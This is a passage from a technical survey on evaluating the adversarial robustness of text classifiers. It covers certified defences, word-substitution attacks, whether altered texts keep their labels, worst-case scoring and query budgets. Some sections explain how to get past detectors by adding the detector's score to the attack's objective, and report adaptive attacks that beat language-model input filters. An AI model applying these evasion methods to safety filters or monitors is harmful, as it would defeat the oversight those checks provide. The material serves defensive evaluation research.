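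Most CLARE and BAE-Insert attacks on RanMASK had timed out in the first test. With the longer limit, RanMASK's accuracy fell by 17.5 points under CLARE and by 13.9 under BAE-Insert, where its lead of almost 11 points over CERT-ED disappeared. The later test used only 200 reviews, so its figures have a margin of error of about seven points, but both drops are larger than that. RanMASK also lost ten points under TextFooler, which had taken an average of 302 seconds per review against RanMASK and 12 against the undefended classifier. Six of the other seven figures moved by less than five points, as one would expect from chance.

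CERT-ED's fall of almost 15 points under CLARE is also consistent with the 600-second limit having cut some attacks short, since they had averaged 504 seconds. The two-hour results are probably still too high, because the 3,000-query limit may now end the search before time runs out.

The claim that CERT-ED is more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 settings rests on a count that mixes direct and transfer attacks, gives a difference of one email as much weight as a difference of nine points, and treats the unfinished CLARE attacks on SatNews as a win. The stronger evidence for CERT-ED is that it led on all five datasets under each of BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug when Huang's group attacked directly. Because CERT-ED is faster, the attacks could query it more times within the time limit, so the limit can't explain that lead.

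### Larger certificates, similar test results

AdaptDel's longer certificates brought no visible advantage under attack. On IMDB, it matched CERT-ED under DeepWordBug and was between 0.5 and 4.5 points behind under the other four attacks. On Spam-assassin and LUN, AdaptDel scored between 92.0% and 96.0% under every attack, and CERT-ED between 94.5% and 96.0%. With 200 texts per dataset, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

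Huang and colleagues expected this. They write that AdaptDel's varying deletion rate is optimized for the worst case that a certificate must cover, which doesn't necessarily help against the particular heuristics of these attacks. AdaptDel also raised the mean certified radius on IMDB only from 2.35 words to 2.86, and half a word makes little difference against an attack that may change ten. The attack tests don't include AdaptDel+, whose certificates on Spam-assassin are about twice as large as AdaptDel's.

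FreeLB had the highest accuracy of the four defences under CLARE and BAE-Insert but only 6.0% under BERT-Attack. An evaluator who ran only the first two attacks would have called it the most robust. The share of reviews that a defence classifies correctly under all five attacks can't exceed its lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is 6.0% for FreeLB, 43.0% for RanMASK, 48.5% for AdaptDel and 53.0% for CERT-ED.

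In the CERT-ED tests, CLARE did worse than TextFooler despite having more ways to change a text, and its search is a more likely explanation than the classifier's robustness. CLARE can replace words, as TextFooler does, and can also insert and merge them. Yet it left the undefended classifier with 50.3% accuracy on IMDB, while TextFooler left it with 8.0%. Stricter checks on meaning may account for some of the difference, but CLARE's much larger search was also more likely to hit the limits on time and queries.

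None of the five attacks exploits AdaptDel's new feature, a deletion rate that rises with length. On IMDB, AdaptDel keeps about 23 words per copy on average, however long the text is. If an attacker pads a 231-word review with 2,079 neutral words, AdaptDel deletes 99% of the words, and an average copy contains only two or three from the original review. CERT-ED, with its fixed deletion rate of 90%, would keep about 23 of the original words, mixed with some 208 neutral ones. This much padding is far beyond what either certificate covers. An adaptive evaluation would test whether it changes AdaptDel's prediction, which requires no elaborate search.

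### Attacks on detectors

A defence may also include a detector that rejects suspicious texts before classification. An attack designed only to change the classifier's answer then has the wrong objective, because that objective doesn't penalise changes that trigger the detector.

Let $m(x')$ be the correct label's lead over its closest rival, which is negative once the classifier is wrong. Let $d(x')$ be the detector's suspicion score and $t$ the threshold above which it rejects a text. An attacker can search for a text that makes

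$$J(x') = \max\{\, m(x'),\; \lambda\,(d(x') - t) \,\}$$

negative, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that puts the two scores on a similar scale. Then the classifier is wrong and the detector lets the text through.

Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.5 and the search has found two candidates. The first has a lead of −2 and a suspicion score of 0.9, and the second has a lead of −0.1 and a score of 0.4. An attack aimed at the classifier alone would select the first, which the detector rejects. With $\lambda = 1$, $J$ is 0.4 for the first and −0.1 for the second, so an attack using the combined objective would select the second, which gets past both the classifier and the detector. A detector tested only on texts like the first will seem much better than it is.

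Weak attacks have repeatedly made image defences look robust. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten published detection methods by building the detector into the attack's objective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented 13 later defences of various kinds, mostly for images. The designers of these defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. Tramèr's group recommends attacking the whole defence at once, with an objective that is as simple as possible and that improves only when the attack gets closer to success. Each defence required its own attack, so no standard program can replace this work.

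Text detectors have had easier tests. Colombo and colleagues say theirs is protected against gradient-based methods because it is not differentiable, so an attacker can't calculate its gradient. Athalye's group got around such obstacles by running the real defence but calculating the gradient from a smooth approximation. Attacks such as TextFooler don't need gradients. If they can query the detector, they can include its score in their objective. If it returns only "accept" or "reject", they can still discard any candidate it rejects.

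Language-model input filters have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks overcame 12 recent defences, including filters. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

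## Whether an altered text still deserves its label

A stronger attack lowers empirical robust accuracy, but part of the drop may come from altered texts whose correct label has changed. Certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy both compare the classifier's answer on an altered text with the correct label of the original. If the change turns a positive review into a negative one, they count the correct answer, "negative", as an error and the wrong answer, "positive", as robust.

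The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that few of the attacks it covered were designed to preserve the correct answer. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attacks use automatic measures of similarity because checking by hand is slow and expensive.

### One inserted word

If a classifier has a certified radius of one edit on the review "The film is good", it must give "The film is not good" the same label. The two reviews express opposite opinions, so whichever label it gives them, it is wrong about one.

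The definition of true robust accuracy hides this because it uses the original label $y_i$ for every text in the perturbation set. Let $y(x')$ be the correct label of the altered text itself. A measure that follows the meaning would be

$$T^*(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y(x') \text{ for every } x' \in B_r(x_i)\big].$$

A perfect classifier scores 100% on $T^*(r)$, but on the usual measure, $T(r)$, it fails on every text that has a neighbour with a different correct label. The two measures agree only if every neighbour has the same correct label as the original text, which no certificate checks.

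A classifier that labels both reviews correctly has a radius of zero on each. Any larger radius is over-robustness, because the classifier ignores a change that matters.

At CERT-ED's 90% random deletion rate, nine out of ten copies that keep "good" have lost "not", so the negation barely affects the vote. With two labels, any text whose winning label has more than 60% of the vote gets a radius of at least one, so adding or removing one "not" cannot change the predicted label. Huang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to single words such as "not" may be why CERT-ED lost more accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews than on any other dataset.

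A small edit is most likely to change the correct label when the text is short. If "love" is the only sign of sentiment in a sentence, a certificate against changing any one word guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when "hate" replaces it. In a long review, adding one "not" seldom reverses the overall opinion, although it can if the reviewer describes the plot neutrally and gives an opinion only at the end.

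A typical CERT-ED certificate on the fake-news dataset LUN covers six edits. Six edits will rarely make an unreliable article reliable, because the evidence is usually spread over the whole article. In a single political claim, however, adding "not" or changing a number can make a false claim true. Whether the label still holds depends on how many words carry the evidence for it, so a certificate against arbitrary edits may suit fake articles but mislead on one-sentence claims.

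### Successful attacks that change the meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the opposite mistake, where a test counts a classifier's response to a real change in meaning as an error. In one, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, as a human reader's probably would. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". A classifier whose answers stayed the same after these changes would have scored better.

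To find out how common this is, the group took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one to ten crowdworkers, next to its original. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The group avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when two sentences share most of their words. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic attack averaged 2.70, both well below the group's proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

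The group then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the word vectors of a substitute and the original from 0.5 to 0.9, and required the whole text to score at least 0.98 on a separate similarity measure. They also used a grammar checker to reject altered texts with new errors. These changes sharply reduced the attack's success rate against BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original rules (%) | Success, stricter rules (%) | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, stricter rules |
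|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | not rated | not rated |

The word-similarity rule had the largest effect. Removing it raised attack success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised success only to 11.6%.

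A much larger search barely raised the low success rates, so the stricter rules seem to leave few adversarial examples to find. Under these rules on MR, TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% of texts with 27 queries per text, and the genetic attack's search succeeded on 12.0% with 4,432. Under TextFooler's original rules, the two searches succeeded on 91.1% and 95.0%. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser rules about meaning, since its search was slightly worse.

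The threshold of 0.9 also gives reason to doubt some certificates. SAFER counts words as synonyms if their similarity is at least 0.8, although the two thresholds are comparable only if the word vectors are. Text-CRS uses lists of up to 250 "synonyms" per word, far more than most English words have. A certificate over such a list may require the classifier to give the same label to texts with different meanings, even though it allows no insertions.

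### Changed meaning and changed labels

A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. Changing "hilarious" to "amusing" in a film review alters its meaning, but the review is still positive. Whether a classifier has made an error depends on the label, but Morris's crowdworkers judged meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had people judge the sentiment of altered texts. They ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which produced 25,283 successful examples. They sampled about 3,000 of these, balanced across attacks and across the share of words changed. All the texts had at most 50 words. Each of the 378 participants first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, without the originals of the altered ones. For each text, participants chose a sentiment and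 said whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

| Attack | Given the original label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
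| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | not applicable |

For BAE and CLARE, participants' labels matched the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks take replacement words from a language model, and in "the film was ___", "bad" fits as well as "good". The similarity checks evidently let many such swaps through. TextFooler instead picks substitutes using word vectors adjusted to push opposites apart. Participants found new grammar errors in only 16.4% of CLARE's texts, the lowest share of any attack, so a fluent text may still not deserve its original label.

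The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the original label. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to whether one of these attacks has changed the text's correct label, although edit-distance certificates measure change by counting edits.

Not every mismatch means that the label changed, since participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. Suppose they make this mistake equally often on altered texts, and let $q$ be the share of altered texts that truly keep their label. The observed agreement is then

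$$0.888\,q + 0.112\,(1-q).$$

Setting this equal to 0.719 gives $q = 0.78$ for all attacks together. The same calculation gives 0.57 for BAE and CLARE and 0.96 for TextFooler. These are rough estimates, because participants found the altered texts less clear and so probably made more mistakes on them.

If about nine in ten of TextFooler's successful examples keep their label, then most of its 86.6% success rate on MR reflects real errors by the classifier. Morris's stricter rules, which sharply reduced that rate, therefore removed many label-preserving examples along with the invalid ones. BERT is robust to substitutions that barely change the meaning, but not to looser ones that still preserve the sentiment.

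A test result can be roughly corrected for invalid examples. Suppose an attack lowers a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90% to 30%, and 57% of the successful examples keep their label. Only about 34 of the 60 lost points are then errors, and the corrected accuracy is 56%. This is an upper limit, because the attack stopped at its first success on each text and might have found a valid example if it had continued past an invalid one.

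The correction also misses cases where the classifier should have changed its answer but didn't. During its search, an attack may try a text whose label has changed. If the classifier keeps its old answer, it is wrong about that text, but the attack continues searching. Neither study could count these errors because both examined only successful attacks.

Invalid examples can do further harm in adversarial training, because they keep the original text's label. A classifier trained to label a "baffling" and "sappy" film positive is learning to be over-robust. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler generated 7,382 examples under its original rules and 825 under the stricter ones. Morris and colleagues found that adding the 7,382 examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, while adding the 825 slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more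 robust.

### A language model as judge

Zhang's group used a language model instead of people to check the examples for Text-CRS. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to classify whether each successful adversarial example was similar in meaning to its original. On average, 73% were classified as similar, ranging from 53% for reordered Amazon reviews to 89% for Amazon reviews with inserted synonyms.

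Zhang and colleagues call this percentage a "deception rate" and take it as a sign of how dangerous the attacks are. It is weak evidence that the altered texts are valid, because a "yes" may mean either that the meaning survived or that the model missed the change. TextFooler's examples passed in 58% of cases on short news items and 85% on film reviews. The group attributes the higher rate on reviews to small changes being harder to detect in longer texts. To separate missed changes from preserved meaning, the group could have included pairs whose meaning was known to differ and counted how often the model accepted them.

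The question also concerns meaning, not the label. If an attack replaces a team's name in a football report, the meaning changes but the topic is still sport. So the 42% of TextFooler's news items that the model rejected may well have kept their labels. The model rejected 27% of all examples, which is close to the 28% that Dyrmishi's participants labelled differently from the original, but this is probably a coincidence because the questions, attacks and tasks differed.

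A newer model would presumably judge better than one from 2023, but it would still be unreliable inside an attack, where the search can exploit its mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of rewrites that change the label, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that submits ten such rewrites has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes running attacks on the similarity checks themselves. Even simple automatic checks can disagree with people. In Dyrmishi's study, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported new errors in 40.6%.

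### Whether an attack must go unnoticed

Many papers require adversarial examples to be imperceptible. This idea comes from image recognition, where two pictures can look identical to a person and still get different labels, but two different texts are never identical to a reader. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. They published Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks, and a simple rule-based attack that they consider more practical than earlier methods.

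On this view, an attacker doesn't have to preserve every nuance or escape notice. A spammer who writes "cl1ck here" succeeds if the message gets through the filter and some recipients click. Morris's group describes a similar case in which people knowingly download an altered copy of an illegal PDF and don't mind the changes as long as they can read it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that fake news, phishing and hate speech must also work on human readers. An insult that nobody recognises does no harm, and awkward wording may reveal that an email is phishing. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts, which means many attacks would be less effective in practice than their success rates suggest. However, the questionnaire had explained computer alteration and asked participants to look for it. People reading their email or scrolling through posts are probably less suspicious, and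 even a suspicious reader may still understand the message.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Dyrmishi's group also says that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. By Chen's argument, the changes to a text don't have to go unnoticed, but the text must still deserve its original label, because a filter makes no mistake when it passes a spam message that no longer advertises anything.

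For spam filters and abuse moderation, it is reasonable to count clumsy or misspelt texts as successful attacks if they still do what the attacker wants. Certificates against a few arbitrary edits also make sense for long messages, where such edits seldom change the correct label. If the attacker needs to convince a careful reader, as in phishing or plagiarism, the altered text must also look natural, and success rates that ignore this will be too high.

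Sentiment tests on film reviews usually check whether a classifier responds to meaning or to accidents of wording. The altered review doesn't have to deceive anyone, so it can look suspicious, but its label must still be correct. In these tests, a classifier should change its answer when someone inserts "not" before "good", so a certificate that rules out this change counts against the classifier.

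## How to design an evaluation that does not overstate robustness

An evaluation starts with a written threat model and a claim, because whether a change such as inserting "not" into a film review counts as an attack depends on what the evaluator wants to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give detailed guidance on testing defences, mainly for image classifiers, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or refuted by almost any experiment.

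### The threat model and the claim

The threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and gains nothing from the opposite error, so the evaluator should attack only the spam. Suppose half the test emails are spam, and the filter stops 60% of the spam under attack and lets all the ordinary mail through. Its overall accuracy is 80%, although 40% of the spam gets through.

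Carlini and colleagues follow a principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The new random deletions that CERT-ED draws for each query meet both conditions. A private synonym list probably meets neither, since an attacker can test which swaps change the scores, and replacing the list may require retraining.

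For text, the attacker's abilities include the kinds and number of edits, the number of queries, and whether the classifier returns scores or only labels. The claim should be one that a test could refute, such as "an attacker who changes at most three words gets no more than 30% of spam emails past the filter". Writing the claim down before the first attack stops the evaluator from later ruling out whichever attack succeeded.

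### Certified accuracy at every radius

The next step is to compute certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack inside the perturbation set. It needs to be plotted at each radius, because a single radius or an average can hide how defences differ. Suppose defence A correctly classifies and certifies 90% of texts against one edit and none against two, while defence B does so for 50% of texts against six edits and certifies no others. B has the larger mean radius, 3.0 against 0.9, but A protects more texts from an attacker who makes one edit. Huang and colleagues compute certified accuracy at each radius when they tune AdaptDel+, to find the largest radius at which it stays above a chosen threshold.

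Wrong predictions must count as failures at every radius. Wang and colleagues' formula for CluCERT counts a text as certified if its radius is large enough, without requiring a correct prediction. Taken literally, it would give a classifier that always answers "positive" a score of 100% at every radius. Their code may well set the radius of a wrong answer to zero, but the formula doesn't show this.

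### Attacks inside and outside the certified set

The evaluator then runs a direct attack that may make at most $r$ edits. This checks the code, because even if the proof is correct, the program may count words differently from the proof or return a radius that is one too high. To check the attack itself, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a model that is known or designed to be insecure. For certificates, the evaluator can attach invented radii to an undefended classifier. If the attack can't break those, its failure to break the real certificates is only weak evidence that they are correct.

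The same runs also give accuracy under attack at each number of edits, which can be plotted as a second curve. True robust accuracy lies between this curve and the certified one, so narrowing a wide gap requires a better proof or a better attack.

The evaluator next tests attacks outside the set, because real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. The evaluator sorts the available attacks into families by the kind of change they make, such as synonyms, misspellings, insertions and rewritten sentences, and keeps at least one family out of the defence's development, including the choice of settings. If the designers adjust the defence after seeing the results on that family, it is no longer unseen and they need another. Several attacks from one family add little. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks, and TextFooler and PWWS, for example, both replace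 words with synonyms.

These results belong in separate rows. Under the same guidance, an attack that exceeds the stated threat model doesn't count as breaking the defence, even if the finding is useful.

### An attack built for the defence

Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive attack the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. To design one, an evaluator first asks why the standard attacks failed. If the scores barely change, the attacker can rescale them; if they are random, the attacker can average them; if a detector rejects the altered text, the attacker can include the detector's score in the search.

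An evaluator can check whether an attack works by switching off parts of the defence. For a randomized classifier, the evaluator can use the same random choices for every query. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness, and the success rate should fall. If an attack fails even when all the protective parts are removed, its failure against the full defence is not evidence that those parts work.

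Designers who have spent months on a defence are poorly placed to break it, so outsiders should also try. Outsiders need the code and the trained model so that they don't have to rebuild the defence themselves. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding defences from a 2018 conference as attacking them.

### Which successes count

As the last step before scoring, the evaluator should check that the altered texts that fooled the classifier still deserve their original labels. People should label these texts without seeing the originals, and the evaluator should mix in unaltered texts to measure the labellers' error rate. The report should give the attack's success rate before and after this check, both calculated over the same set of texts.

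*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which read instructions and a text and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. Two outside language models answered each altered task without seeing the correct answer, and an attack passed the check only if both still answered correctly. The group built its attacks against a model called Jev. At least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of the texts that Jev had answered correctly, but this fell to 36.6% when only attacks that passed the check were counted. The lower figure may be too low, because a misspelling that confuses Jev may also confuse one of the outside models, even though a person would read it easily.

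The search for an adversarial example should also continue after producing an invalid one. Lan's group partly achieved this by keeping the results of several attacks on each text, so only one attack had to produce a valid example.

### Scoring each text by its worst case

Since an attacker needs only one attack to work, the evaluator should count a text as robust only if the classifier is right under every attack. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, worst-case accuracy is

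$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The minimum is one only if the classifier still labels the text correctly after every attack. Suppose a classifier labels ten texts correctly, and we then run three attacks on each. In the table, ✓ means the label is still correct after the attack.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
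|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Misspellings | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Paraphrase | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |

Average accuracy across the attacks is 70%, and accuracy under the most effective attack is also 70%. But the classifier withstands all three attacks only on texts 9 and 10, so its worst-case accuracy is 20%. Lan and colleagues define success rates for both ways of counting. Their rate per text would be 80% here, since at least one attack succeeds on eight of the ten texts. Their rate per altered text would be 30%, since nine of the 30 attempts succeed.

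Carlini and colleagues write that the most effective attack usually comes close to the worst case in practice. This is less likely for text, because attacks from different families exploit different weaknesses.

A reader can only estimate a range for worst-case accuracy from separate averages for each attack. In the direct attacks on CERT-ED reported by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on LUN fell from 99.3% to between 92.4% and 96.6% under the five attacks. If each attack broke different texts, the losses would add up to 25 points, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 74.3% to 92.4%. On AG News the losses add up to 146.6 points, more than the 92.0% that the classifier got right before the attacks, so the worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 54.4%. Readers could calculate the exact figures from a published file with the outcome of every attack on each text.

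Worst-case scoring can make a classifier with random outputs look less robust than it is, because each extra attempt is another chance of a wrong answer by luck. Lan and colleagues therefore also reran the unaltered texts to see how often the answer changed without an attack. *JevAdvBench* (2026), another benchmark for Jev, likewise uses a noise floor to allow for random variation in the outputs.

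### Query budgets and unfinished searches

Accuracy under attack depends on how long the attack may search, so the evaluator should report it as a curve. If the log records the query at which each attack succeeded, a single long run gives the accuracy at every smaller budget. An invented example:

| Queries allowed per text | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
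| Accuracy under attack (%) | 81 | 70 | 58 | 50 | 47 | 47 |

An evaluator who stopped at 2,000 queries would have reported 58%, 11 points too high for this attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of the search to test whether success rises. In the table, the attack passes this test only at 8,000 queries. They note that more than 100,000 queries isn't unusual for black-box attacks on images.

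A flat curve shows that this search has stopped finding adversarial examples, but others may still exist. TextFooler goes through its list of words once and stops, so its curve flattens no matter how many queries remain. The evaluator should then widen the search, for instance by keeping several candidates at each step or starting from different words. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure, and not treating them as evidence that no successful change exists.

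An attack search that times out is inconclusive. In the CERT-ED tests, Huang and colleagues counted timeouts as failed attacks, along with CLARE searches that used up all 10,000 queries. Reporting both as unresolved avoids treating a slow attack as evidence of robustness.

Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, the classifier gets 80 wrong before any attack, the attack breaks 300, the search finishes without success on 500, and it is cut off before finishing on the other 120. Accuracy under attack would be 50% if a longer search broke all 120 and 62% if it broke none. The evaluator should report both numbers. On SatNews, where every CLARE attack on CERT-ED timed out, the result would be "between 0% and 93.2%" instead of 93.2%.

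Certificates can narrow this range when the attack is limited to a certain number of edits. If a correctly classified text has a certified radius of three, no three-edit attack can succeed on it, so the evaluator can count it as robust even though the search did not finish.

These limits concern one attack with unlimited time. A better attack could still push accuracy below the lower one.

### Sampling error

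The test texts are a sample, so chance affects every percentage. With $n$ texts and a measured accuracy $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

CERT-ED scored 54.4% on 1,000 AG News texts under BERT-Attack. The formula gives a margin of 3.1 points, so the accuracy on all such texts probably lies between 51% and 58%. With 200 texts the margin would be 6.9 points. Attacking whole test sets, as Wang and Lin do, shrinks the margin but takes a long time when the defence is slow. An evaluator with limited computing time may learn more from a thorough attack on 1,000 texts than from a hasty one on 10,000.

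Testing two defences on the same texts allows a more precise comparison. RanMASK scored 45.1% in the same test, 9.3 points below CERT-ED. If the two had been tested on separate samples, the margin of error on this difference would be 4.4 points. If they were instead tested on the same 1,000 texts, and CERT-ED alone withstood the attack on 150 of them and RanMASK alone on 57, the margin would be 2.8 points, because the texts on which both succeeded or both failed would add no noise.

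This kind of margin does not account for a weak attack. If the attack's search stops too early, the robustness estimate can be very precise and still be 20 points too high.

### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the evaluation is sound. Each of these should send the evaluator back to the attack or the code before publication:

- **An attack inside the certified set beats the certificate.** Accuracy under the attack is below certified accuracy at the same radius.
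- **Unlimited change leaves accuracy above chance.** With the limits on edits and meaning removed, an attack could simply replace a positive review with a negative one. Accuracy should fall to zero, and if it stays above the level of guessing, the search isn't working.
- **A transfer attack does better than a direct one.** A direct attacker could have submitted the transferred texts too, so the direct search has missed something. The evaluator should compare the two on the same texts. On SatNews, for example, transferred CLARE examples lowered CERT-ED's accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%, while the direct attack, which never finished, broke nothing.
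- **Accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out.** The last point on the curve is then only an upper limit on what the attack would leave.

Carlini and colleagues add that allowing larger changes to an input should never make an attack less successful, and that random search should not find adversarial examples that the main attack misses. They suggest at least 10,000 random attempts per input. For text, the evaluator could try random combinations of allowed substitutes. This takes little programming and doesn't depend on the classifier's scores.

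### What guidance, toolkits and benchmarks leave out

The 2019 checklist covers the threat model, adaptive attacks, worst-case scoring, the length of the search and most of these warning signs. It recommends investigating provable methods where the model allows them, but it has no items for certified accuracy by radius, attacks inside a certified set, label checks, timeouts or sampling error. Omitting label checks makes sense for images, where the usual threat model assumes that small pixel changes do not alter the correct label. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

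Toolkits such as TextAttack and OpenAttack make the early steps easy by supplying ready-made attacks, although Wang and Lin noted in 2025 that neither included any from after 2020. No toolkit can supply an adaptive attack for a defence that its programmers have never seen, so anyone who runs only the default attacks skips the most important step.

Benchmarks tend to skip adaptive attacks because they apply the same attacks to every entrant. Wang and Lin averaged the accuracy loss across their two attacks instead of taking the worst case for each text. They gave the average number of queries per successful attack, but did not show how results changed with the number of queries. They also did not report certified accuracy.

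Colombo and colleagues published adversarial examples from nine attacks, so other researchers don't have to run the attacks themselves. But the attacks targeted undefended classifiers, so the examples only test whether those attacks transfer to a new defence. The group also left out attacks that were too weak to fool the classifiers, which limits the number of easy cases in the benchmark.

*DecisionRobust* includes the label check and worst-case scoring that the other two lack. This protocol holds out attack families, whereas *DecisionRobust* holds out models, and 24 of its 30 models played no part in selecting the final attacks. This shows whether attacks carry over to new models, but not whether a defence withstands new kinds of attack. Every model except Jev faces only transferred word and sentence changes. Lan and colleagues also favoured altered texts that had fooled several models,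 so the success rates on the final set can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often a fresh attack would succeed.

### A model results table

The table reports an invented evaluation of a spam filter on 1,000 spam emails. It tests the claim proposed earlier that an attacker who changes at most three words gets no more than 30% of spam past the filter. The ranges come from unresolved searches, and sampling error can shift the results by up to three percentage points either way.

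| Test | Correct (%) | Claim that the row supports |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | The filter catches 95% of ordinary spam. |
| Fixed list of misspellings | 94 | The filter tolerates these particular changes. |
| Certified, one edit | 88 | No single word edit gets more than 12% of the spam through. |
| Certified, three edits | 74 | No attack with up to three edits gets more than 26% through. |
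| Certified, six edits | 41 | No attack with up to six edits gets more than 59% through. |
| Direct attack, up to three edits | 81–83 | True robust accuracy at three edits is at most 83%. |
| Transfer attack, any number of edits | 84 | The filter resists examples found on this substitute classifier. |
| Held-out family: rewritten sentences | 60–63 | The filter resists this rewriting program, which its designers never used, on about 60% of emails. |
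| Adaptive attack, any number of edits | 38–43 | An attacker who knows the defence gets at least 57% through. |
| Worst case over all attacks | 31–36 | At most 36% of emails survive everything tried so far. |

The three-edit claim holds on these emails because the certificate limits the attacker to 26%. It also holds, narrowly, for similar emails in general, because the margin of error on 74% is 2.7 points. No row supports calling the filter "84% robust", the figure a paper would report if it included only the transfer test.

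The row with fixed misspellings resembles an experiment by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained a text-message spam filter to 98.75% accuracy, then tested it on a few spam messages altered with digits in place of letters, extra spaces and a friendly closing phrase. None of the changes made the filter accept spam as an ordinary message. But the changes came from a fixed list, not a search, and the researchers describe the experiment as a controlled robustness test, not an attack study. Such a row can reveal a very fragile filter, but it can't support any claim about an attacker who reads the scores and tries again.

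If an abstract has room for only two numbers, they should be certified accuracy, with its radius, and worst-case accuracy, with the list of attacks. In this example, certified accuracy is 74% for any three word edits, and worst-case accuracy is at most 36% for the attacks tried without that limit.
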